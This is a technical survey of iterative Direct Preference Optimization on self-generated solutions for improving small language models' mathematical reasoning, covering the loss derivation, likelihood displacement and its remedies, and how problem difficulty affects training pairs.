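# Iterative Direct Preference Optimization on self-generated data for reasoning in small language models

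## What the method is and where it came from

Iterative Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on self-generated data is a method for improving a language model's reasoning by training it on its own attempts at problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a simple program checks which of them end in the right answer, and training makes the right solutions more likely relative to the wrong ones. The improved model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats. Most of the work concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

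Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give a typical training problem in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell altogether? Suppose a small model writes four solutions. One halves 48 to get 24, adds the two months and reaches 72. Another multiplies 48 by 1.5 and also reaches 72. A third doubles 48 instead of halving it, adds the two months and reaches 144. The fourth stops after finding May's total of 24. The known answer is 72, so the two right solutions and two wrong ones make two training pairs. After training on these and thousands of pairs from other problems, the model tries Natalia's problem again.

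The whole procedure is a loop of four steps:

1. The current model writes several solutions to every training problem.
2. A verifier marks each solution right or wrong, usually by comparing its final answer with the known one.
3. A script matches right solutions with wrong solutions to the same problem. The right solution is the winner of the pair and the wrong one is the loser.
4. DPO training widens the gap in log-probability between winner and loser, relative to a frozen copy of the model, the reference model.

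Pang and colleagues ran four rounds, or passes through the loop, on grade-school problems, using the model from each round as both the starting point and the reference model for the next. A problem yields no pair for a round if its four solutions are all right or all wrong. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies such closed loops as "self-generated optimization", as opposed to a single update on a fixed dataset.

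### The basic terms

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. There is no agreed line between small and large models, so in this report "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters. Some of the founding papers used Meta's Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times that size, so their figures may not hold for small models.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, and it matters a good deal for small models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained the same model to give the answer without any steps, it solved only 5.2%.

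Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given solutions by raising their probability. SFT uses only good examples, whereas DPO pairs each good example with a bad one, and the model's own mistakes can serve as the bad examples.

The verifier is whatever marks an answer right or wrong. In most of the work below, it is a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with the known answer. Cobbe and colleagues used "verifier" to mean a second neural network that estimates whether a solution is correct, and some papers still use it that way.

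Two measures of accuracy recur. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. If the model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent try, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at one half, as Natalia's four solutions suggest, pass@1 is 50% and pass@4 is about 94%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues kept training their 6-billion-parameter model on the same data, its pass@1 continued to rise while its pass@100 fell, because the model became overconfident and its guesses became too similar.

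### What "self-generated" covers

The same model writes both the winning and the losing solutions. The problems and known answers nearly always come from people, and often some worked solutions do too. Wang, Li and Lu (2024), in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, begin with SFT on human solutions before the model generates any data. Pang and colleagues add the human solution to the possible winners for each grade-school problem, so that a problem the model never solves can still supply a pair. Their multiple-choice science questions had no worked solutions, so the questions the model never solved supplied no pairs.

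Some papers use the term even more loosely. *LegalDrill* (2026), which trains small models for legal reasoning, describes an iterative DPO in which a stronger teacher model may help produce the pairs. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues train a model to judge its own reasoning steps, but despite the "self" in the title, they prepare it with material from OpenAI's o1 model, which split 28,889 solutions into steps and wrote several thousand example judgements.

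### From STaR to iterative DPO

Repeatedly training a model on its own correct solutions predates DPO. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it generate reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round of solutions, but restarted each fine-tuning run from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

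The STaR paper points out that the model learns nothing from questions it fails, so progress ends once it stops solving new ones. To address this, STaR put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This brought hard questions back into training, but with reasoning written to fit a known answer. STaR still discarded the wrong solutions. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a successor called V-STaR paired correct solutions with wrong ones and applied DPO, but only to train a separate verifier. The model that solved the problems still learned by SFT.

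DPO came from research on chat assistants. The usual way to fit a model to human preferences was to collect people's choices between two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the choices directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They tested it on the sentiment of generated text, on summaries and on single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not test it on mathematics, and they trained on a fixed set of answer pairs rather than in repeated rounds.

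Others soon began applying DPO in repeated rounds. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, credit the name "Iterative DPO" to Xu and colleagues (2023), who scored each new batch of answers with a fixed external reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes iterative DPO as an on-policy method, meaning that the training data come from the current model. *SIRI* (2025) distinguishes two lines of iterative training, one that repeats fine-tuning on filtered samples and one that applies DPO to positive and negative samples. The reasoning version draws on both, taking its answer check from STaR and its use of rejected answers from DPO.

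### Why chat improved before reasoning did

Yuan and colleagues removed the external reward model. Their Llama 2 70B model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them itself out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a chat benchmark rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

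The prompts were derived from a general chat dataset with few reasoning tasks, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is part of what held the reasoning scores back.

The scoring seems to be the deeper problem. The instructions gave points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity, but none depended on whether a calculation was right. A model scoring this way can tell a helpful reply from an unhelpful one, but on the problem about Natalia's clips it could easily prefer a fluent solution with the wrong answer, 144, to a curt one with the right answer, 72. The model's answers also more than doubled in average length over the rounds, and the authors acknowledge that length may account for some of the apparent gain. Zhang and colleagues add that a single score for a whole solution does not locate the faulty step, and that models score long solutions less consistently than they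 compare two of them. When they ran ordinary self-rewarding on a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, its average over six mathematics benchmarks went from 51.9% to 50.2%, then 51.1%, then 53.1%, a small net gain of 1.2 percentage points.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that does not score answers. It always treats a human answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Training therefore makes the model's own solution to a word problem less likely even when it is correct, and the model has nothing left to learn once it writes as well as the human data. SPIN still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's grade-school mathematics score by more than 10%, so there is at least one exception to the common, and otherwise fair, view that early iterated preference training did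 little for reasoning.

Pang and colleagues then adapted the loop to reasoning, still on Llama 2 70B. They kept the same problems in every round, replaced the model's self-scoring with known answers, and added a term to the loss that raises the probability of the winning response itself. Known answers alone were not enough. Ordinary DPO, trained on the same first-round pairs without the extra term, scored slightly below SFT on human solutions.

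In the same year, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to small models, from Flan-T5 models with under a billion parameters to Llama models with 7 and 8 billion. Their variant alternates DPO, which produces a model that writes better solutions, with SFT, which trains the original base model on the correct ones to produce the model for the next round. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) runs two or three rounds of the approach, and *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) applies it to individual reasoning steps, with new pairs from the current model each time.

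### The benchmarks

Five test sets account for most of the reported results.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems at grade-school level, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 competition problems (7,500 for training, 5,000 for testing) in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with final answers that a program can check.
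- MATH-500 is the part of the MATH test set that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, held back for testing after they moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
- AMC23 is a set of 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12A and 12B, two American high-school contests, as *AlphaOne* (2025) describes it.
- AIME24 combines the two 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for students who do well in the AMC. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

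The AMC label can be ambiguous. Some papers cite Hugging Face's *aimo-validation-amc* for it, a dataset of 83 problems from 2022 and 2023, reworded from multiple choice so that each has a whole-number answer. The contest sets are also so small that one problem is worth 2.5 percentage points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24.

### Why people do this, and what the verifier misses

Small models are usually trained on their own solutions because this is cheaper than the main alternative, copying solutions from a larger model. Wang and colleagues object that copying takes a great deal of computation and relies on closed commercial models whose behaviour is hard to predict. DPO reduces computation further because the model writes its solutions once per round rather than continuously during training. The argument for the method rests more on these savings than on peak accuracy. In Wang and colleagues'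 comparison, several models of the same size that had learned from a larger model's solutions scored well above theirs.

A frontier model has no larger model to learn from. Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding with this case in mind, because human feedback may not be good enough to train a system that outperforms people. Studying what happens when a model generates its own training data takes less compute with small models.

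Pang and colleagues assume a check on the final answer but not on the steps, so a solution with faulty reasoning can enter the training data as a winner. For example, a fifth solution to Natalia's problem might take half of 48 to be 22, then add 48 and 22 and get 72. The two errors cancel, and the verifier marks the solution correct. Lightman and colleagues call this kind of feedback outcome supervision, and contrast it with process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. They consider process supervision better for alignment because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. Under outcome supervision, anyone who later reads a chain of thought to learn how a model reached its answer is relying on reasoning that nobody checked. *PRIME* (2026) tests whether verifiers detect when the reasoning and the final answer disagree. Accuracy figures are little help in spotting the problem.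 Lightman and colleagues cite earlier work on grade-school mathematics in which the two kinds of supervision led to similar final scores, although process supervision produced less faulty reasoning.

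## How the loss learns from a right and a wrong answer

The DPO loss is a single number computed from a winner and a loser, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The loss falls whenever the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, even if the winner's own probability drops. This is a weakness for reasoning, and several groups have tried to explain or fix it since 2024.

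### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model. For a given problem, let p(y) be the probability that the model in training writes solution y, q(y) the probability that the reference model writes it, and r(y) the reward for it. Training should maximise

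average of r(y) − β × KL(p‖q)

where the average runs over solutions that the model writes. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the same solutions. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

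This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

h(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible solution, so that the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p‖h). The first part does not depend on the model in training, and the second is at its best when p and h are identical. The ideal model is therefore the reference model with each solution reweighted by its reward.

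Suppose a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model solves Natalia's problem half the time. The ideal model then solves it 73% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every text the model could write. DPO gets round this by reading the solution backwards. If p is the ideal model for some reward, that reward must be

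r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which gives the probability that a judge prefers solution w to solution l as σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term β log Z is the same for both solutions, so it cancels. It cancels only because both solutions answer the same problem, which is why the loop never pairs a right answer to one problem with a wrong answer to another. Maximising the probability of the observed preferences then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

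loss = −log σ( β log(p(w)/q(w)) − β log(p(l)/q(l)) )

Rafailov and colleagues call β log(p(y)/q(y)) the implicit reward, since the language model's own probabilities do the job of a reward model.

The Bradley–Terry model is a slightly odd fit for mathematics because it describes judges who sometimes pick the worse answer, whereas a verifier that compares final numbers always ranks the correct 72 above the incorrect 144. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, but it stays above zero for any finite gap.

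### The gradient and the role of β

Write s(y) for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(s(l) − s(w)) × ( ∇ log p(w) − ∇ log p(l) )

Each training step moves the model's parameters against this gradient. The bracketed term pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal weight. The σ factor sets how much the pair contributes to the update. It is one half at the start, when the model still equals the reference, and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to separate the two solutions. If the model moves the wrong way on a pair, the factor grows towards one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

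In the original objective, β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it scales a gap in log-probability into a gap in reward, and so determines how soon the push fades. If the gap has widened by 13 since the start, the σ factor is 0.21 with β at 0.1, but only 0.0015 with β at 0.5. A larger β therefore makes the push fade sooner and keeps the model closer to where it began. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 on grade-school problems and chose 0.1.

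### A lower loss with a less likely winner

A solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the words and word fragments the model writes one at a time), so a long solution has a large negative value. In a hypothetical pair with β at 0.1, the winner starts at −50 and the loser at −52. After some training, the winner is at −55 and the loser is at −70.

| | Before | After |
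|---|---|---|
| Winner's log-probability | −50 | −55 |
| Loser's log-probability | −52 | −70 |
| Widening of the gap | 0 | 13 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.241 |
| NLL term (weight 1, 100 tokens) | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Total | 1.193 | 0.791 |

The DPO loss has fallen by almost two thirds, even though the right answer is now about 150 times less likely than before (e^5 ≈ 148). The loss fell because the wrong answer's probability fell by a larger factor.

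Pang and colleagues add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the ordinary SFT loss on the winner:

−α × log p(w) / (number of tokens in the winner)

They tried weights α from 0.25 to 2 and used 1. In the example, the term rises from 0.500 to 0.550 as the winner becomes less likely, but the total loss still falls from 1.193 to 0.791, so the term discourages the drop but doesn't prevent it. At the start of training, each extra unit of log-probability gap lowers the DPO loss by about 0.05, while each unit the winner falls raises the added term by 0.01. Lowering the winner by one unit therefore still reduces the total loss if the loser falls by more than 1.2 units, compared with more than 1 unit under plain DPO.

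### What the NLL term did for accuracy

Pang and colleagues found that even this weak brake made a big difference. They trained Llama 2 70B, which is not a small model, for one round on GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
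| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the winners | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the winners, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the term raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Without it, DPO did worse than SFT on the winners alone. Running SFT first did not help plain DPO either, so the model seems to need training on the winners during DPO, not just beforehand.

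The results in the other columns are less clear-cut. On MATH, SFT on the winning answers produced most of the gain, and using the losing answers as well added only 0.9 points, even with the NLL term. On the science questions, plain DPO worked well, and the NLL term added about two points.

Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of winners and losers during training. On GSM8K, SFT on the winners raised the log-probability of the losers almost as much as that of the winners, although the training data contained no losers. Plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the winners, especially when it started from the SFT model. DPO with the NLL term raised the log-probability of the winners and lowered that of the losers. The winners' log-probability is at best a partial guide to accuracy. On MATH and the science questions, it barely moved under plain DPO, but accuracy did not change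 on one and rose by five points on the other.

Pang and colleagues argue for the term only when the pairs come mostly from the previous round's model, so both solutions start out reasonably likely. They leave open whether pairs from other sources need it.

Plain DPO is unreliable in smaller models too. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), which proposes a loss with feedback on every step, reports plain DPO as a baseline on four models. GSM8K accuracy fell on three of them, by 7.0, 16.2 and 61.0 points, and rose by 0.9 points on the fourth. The largest drop, from 88.3% to 27.3%, is so big that it probably had some cause besides a gradual loss of good solutions.

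*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) found milder effects with 1.5-billion-parameter models. DPO on randomly chosen right and wrong solutions added 0.6 to 0.8 points on GSM8K but lowered MATH accuracy in two of three model families. The paper attributes this to noisy pairs, since the right solution may reach its answer by flawed reasoning and the wrong one may be sound up to a single arithmetic slip. This explanation does not involve right solutions becoming less probable during training, and accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish between the two causes.

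### Why the winner falls

The average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall even though the loss has improved. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave this problem its usual name, likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

The cause is that both solutions depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small DPO step does to each. Let g(w) be the gradient of the winner's log-probability, the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and g(l) the same for the loser. Then, with C a positive number,

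change in log p(w) ≈ C × ( |g(w)|² − g(w)·g(l) )

change in log p(l) ≈ C × ( g(w)·g(l) − |g(l)|² )

The product g(w)·g(l) measures how far the two directions agree. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero, so the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely. If they agree strongly, pushing the loser down also pushes the winner down. For example, if |g(w)|² is 4, |g(l)|² is 9 and the product is 5, the winner changes by −1 and the loser by −4, in units of C. The gap grows by 3, which lowers the loss, but both solutions become less likely.

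The gap cannot shrink in such a step, because its change is proportional to |g(w) − g(l)|². But the winner's probability falls whenever the inner product of the two gradients exceeds |g(w)|². Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling between the two solutions gradient entanglement. They often saw larger gradients for losers than for winners, in which case both probabilities tend to fall. If the winner's gradient is much larger, both may rise.

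*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) extends the analysis to a wide family of losses. The directions g(w) and g(l) depend on the model and the data, and the choice of loss only sets how hard training pushes along each. DPO always pushes equally hard on both. Adding the NLL term strengthens only the push on the winner. At the start of the earlier example, that push rises from 0.050 to 0.060 while the push on the loser stays at 0.050. With the gradients just used, the winner's change goes from −1 to −0.2, so the winner still falls, but by less. Once the gap has widened by 13, the DPO push has faded to 0.021 but the NLL push is still 0.010, so the same gradients would now raise the winner. The NLL term therefore matters more as the gap widens.

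Training on many pairs at once can also make preferred answers less likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, provided that updates to other answers do not interfere. A right solution wins every comparison with a wrong one, so by this rule its probability should always rise. In their experiments, the winner's probability rose after one step on a single pair, but many winners' probabilities fell after one step on a whole batch. They attribute this partly to answers having similar meanings, which lets an update aimed at one answer affect another. The reasoning loop seems especially prone to this, since Pang and colleagues build ten pairs from solutions to each grade-school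 problem.

Probability lost by the winner and loser goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely. A model turns scores for every possible next token into probabilities, and pushing one token down raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and uses it to help explain unexpected results of DPO on pairs from other models.

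### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues distinguish benign displacement, in which the answers that gain probability are as good as the winner, from catastrophic displacement, in which they are much worse. They first looked for catastrophic displacement in a very simple setting, where the prompt contained a statement and the model answered with a single token whether it agreed. After a little SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with ten prompts for each pair of tokens.

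When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. The drop could be just as large but harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

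The model represents each token by a vector, and DPO moves the model's internal state along the difference between the winner's vector and the loser's. If the winner is "No" and the loser is "Never", their vectors share most of their negative meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes most of that meaning. The difference has little to do with "No" and may point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the model computes at each position in a text to predict the next token. Add up these vectors over the winner to get H(w), and over the loser to get H(l). The score is then

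CHES = H(w)·H(l) − |H(w)|²

A high score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair as similar. The formula has the same form as the condition under which the preferred answer's probability falls, but it uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients. Computing the score requires only one pass through the data and no training.

The score was tested by using it to rank pairs from two chat datasets, then training models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a group, the more the probability of its winners fell. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner.

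They then trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers, with refusals preferred. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. Refusal was the only goal, but training lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

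Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. This is the main evidence that choosing distinct pairs can work better than changing the loss, though this filtering discards most of the data.

### Why reasoning is exposed

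A right and a wrong solution to the same problem often share most of their text. The solutions to Natalia's problem that end in 72 and 144 both restate April's 48 clips, work out May's total and add the two. They diverge where one halves 48 to get May's total and the other doubles it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show, in simplified settings, that g(w)·g(l) grows as two answers share more tokens, even though the product can be negative at individual tokens. Training should change the model at the point where the solutions diverge, but the loss depends on the probability of each whole solution.

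The second difficulty is that math problems have few acceptable answers. A chat model that becomes less likely to give one good reply can often give another. Razin and colleagues infer from the success of DPO and similar methods in general instruction-following that displacement may often be benign there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment (2026)* gives the scarcity of correct responses as a reason displacement can do harm in mathematics.

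A drop in the probability of one right solution does not necessarily make the model less accurate, because accuracy depends on the combined probability of all the solutions that reach 72. There are an enormous number of ways to write out the reasoning, and the model will almost never reproduce a solution with a log-probability of −50 word for word. If the winner that halves 48 becomes 150 times less likely and its lost probability passes to the solution that multiplies 48 by 1.5, accuracy stays the same. Accuracy falls when right solutions lose probability as a group, and a curve for the training winners alone cannot show whether this has happened.

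The results of the refusal experiment also may not fully apply to mathematics. Its worst pairs held two answers of the same type, and pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores. The reasoning loop always pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so it never produces the closest equivalent of two refusals, which would be two right or two wrong answers. But a right and a wrong answer can share some of their working, and it is uncertain how far this cancels the advantage of pairing different types.

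*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization (2025)* provides more direct evidence on small models. It studies models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several newly generated answers to the same problem. Penalising wrong answers made right answers less likely or barely changed their likelihood, so the problem also occurs outside DPO and chat.

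### Remedies

The remedies are hard to compare because their inventors tested most of them on chat or summarization. Only the NLL term has been tested directly in the reasoning loop.

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), is a similar loss. As Yuan, Zeng and colleagues describe it, the loss is identical to DPO while the winner is at least as likely as under the reference model, and adds a penalty when the winner falls below that level. The penalty would apply in the worked example, since the winner has dropped from −50 to −55. Unlike the NLL term, the penalty has no effect when the winner is above its starting point.

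Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. *Self-Explore (2024)*, a self-training method for mathematics, followed this idea and chose pairs with the largest edit distance. Choosing pairs this way seems a weak safeguard, because edit distance did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' chat experiments, although they did not run the comparison on mathematics.

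Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the loser instead. They multiply the loser's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, so lowering the loser's probability reduces the loss by less. Their analysis shows that when the two gradients agree, a smaller factor protects the winner's probability but usually leaves a narrower gap between winner and loser. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on chat data and tested them on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten. The best of 16 settings raised Llama's score from 6.51 under DPO to 6.74, and Qwen's from 6.88 to 7.04. But only seven settings beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen, and a factor of 0.5 hurt both models. The method clearly protects the winner's probability, but whether that improves the model depends on the factor, and Yang and colleagues give no reasoning results to guide the choice.

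Chen, Wu and colleagues use a method called reward calibration to adjust, during training, how strongly the loss pushes on the winner and the loser. The method aims to lower the loser's probability without lowering the winner's. They report better results on downstream tasks in several settings, and the method works with many existing losses.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) propose a more fundamental change in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replacing the penalty from which DPO is derived. They trace part of the problem to the KL divergence. For each answer, the KL penalty depends on t = p(y)/q(y), the ratio of its new probability to its original one, through the function t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37 rather than at t = 1. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible answers, because their probabilities must add up to one. But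 the DPO loss uses only the answers in the training pairs. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty on those answers alone, and that its ideal solution leaves each of them with at most 37% of its original probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. This is almost always true in mathematics, where there is nearly always another way to write a correct solution.

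SquaredPO instead uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. In effect, β grows as an answer becomes less likely. If β starts at 0.1, the winner's log-probability stays the same and the loser's falls by 3, the DPO loss is 0.554 but the SquaredPO loss is only 0.002, so widening the gap further can barely reduce it.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model's. After four passes through the data, SquaredPO won 51.0% of comparisons and DPO won 34.7%. The new loss mostly prevented damage rather than improving the model. Preferred summaries still became less likely, though by less than with DPO, and DPO was slightly ahead after a single pass. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs made at most about one and a half passes over each round's pairs, so SquaredPO may help the reasoning loop less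 than it helped summarization after four passes.

The GRPO study reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most lower the probability of right answers, which comes closer to correcting a solution only where it goes wrong. This improved GRPO on mathematics with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Those sizes are more relevant to small models than Llama 2 70B is, but GRPO samples new answers throughout training, so the gains may not carry over to DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

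## Choosing a model and problems it can learn from

A model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because each training pair needs both a correct and an incorrect solution. Choosing a model and choosing problems are therefore a single decision, which depends on how often the model solves those problems.

### The chance of getting a pair

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try and writes N solutions. They are all right with probability p^N and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Only one of these can happen at a time, so the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong solution is

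1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of solving the problem in one try | 4 solutions | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% | 56% |

With eight sampled solutions, a problem the model solves half the time almost always yields a pair. A problem it solves 2% of the time yields one only 15% of the time, and sampling sixteen solutions raises this only to 28%. Very easy problems also rarely yield pairs, so the supply shrinks as the model learns to solve its training problems.

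If the script uses every right–wrong pair, problems of medium difficulty supply an even larger share of the data. The expected number of pairs is N(N − 1) × p(1 − p). With eight solutions, that is 14 for a problem solved half the time and about 1 for a problem solved 2% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) also appears in a result for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that a GRPO step on a problem changes its success rate in proportion to (p(1 − p))^1.5 if the marking has no errors. By that formula, a problem solved 5% of the time improves about 12 times more slowly than one solved half the time. The derivation does not cover DPO, which gives a rare pair the same starting weight as any other.

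Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, use "correct answer coverage" to mean the average of p over a set of problems. They estimate it by sampling many answers to each problem and taking the share that are correct. The spread of success rates across problems is worth checking too, because models with the same coverage can yield very different numbers of pairs. If a model solves every problem half the time, coverage is 0.5 and eight solutions per problem yield a pair for 99% of problems. If it solves half the problems 98% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, coverage is still 0.5, but only 15% of problems yield a pair.

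In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's open models, write ten solutions to each of about 8,300 medical exam questions. More than 500 questions got no correct solution, and most of the correct solutions came from easy questions.

### Does coverage predict which training works?

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of iterative training on three models and four tasks. The tasks were commonsense questions (CSQA), GSM8K, MATH and short Python programs (MBPP). They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's solutions, then sampled 50 answers per problem in each round. One version applied SFT to the right answers, another applied DPO to pairs of right and wrong answers, and the third alternated the two. The table gives coverage and accuracy after the initial fine-tuning and the best accuracy each version reached in any round, sorted from highest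 coverage to lowest.

| Model and task | Coverage | Start | SFT | DPO | SFT–DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CSQA | 0.875 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, CSQA | 0.828 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CSQA | 0.825 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.802 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MBPP | 0.629 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.627 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
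| LLaMA-3-8B, MBPP | 0.545 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MBPP | 0.539 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.398 | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MATH | 0.281 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MATH | 0.167 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 0.143 | 11.56 | 15.38 | 15.26 | 17.58 |

Wu and colleagues propose that the two versions with DPO win when coverage is above 0.5 and SFT wins when it is lower. This rule fits 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is Mistral-7B on MATH, where coverage is only 0.143 but alternating SFT and DPO reached 17.58%, against 15.38% for SFT alone.

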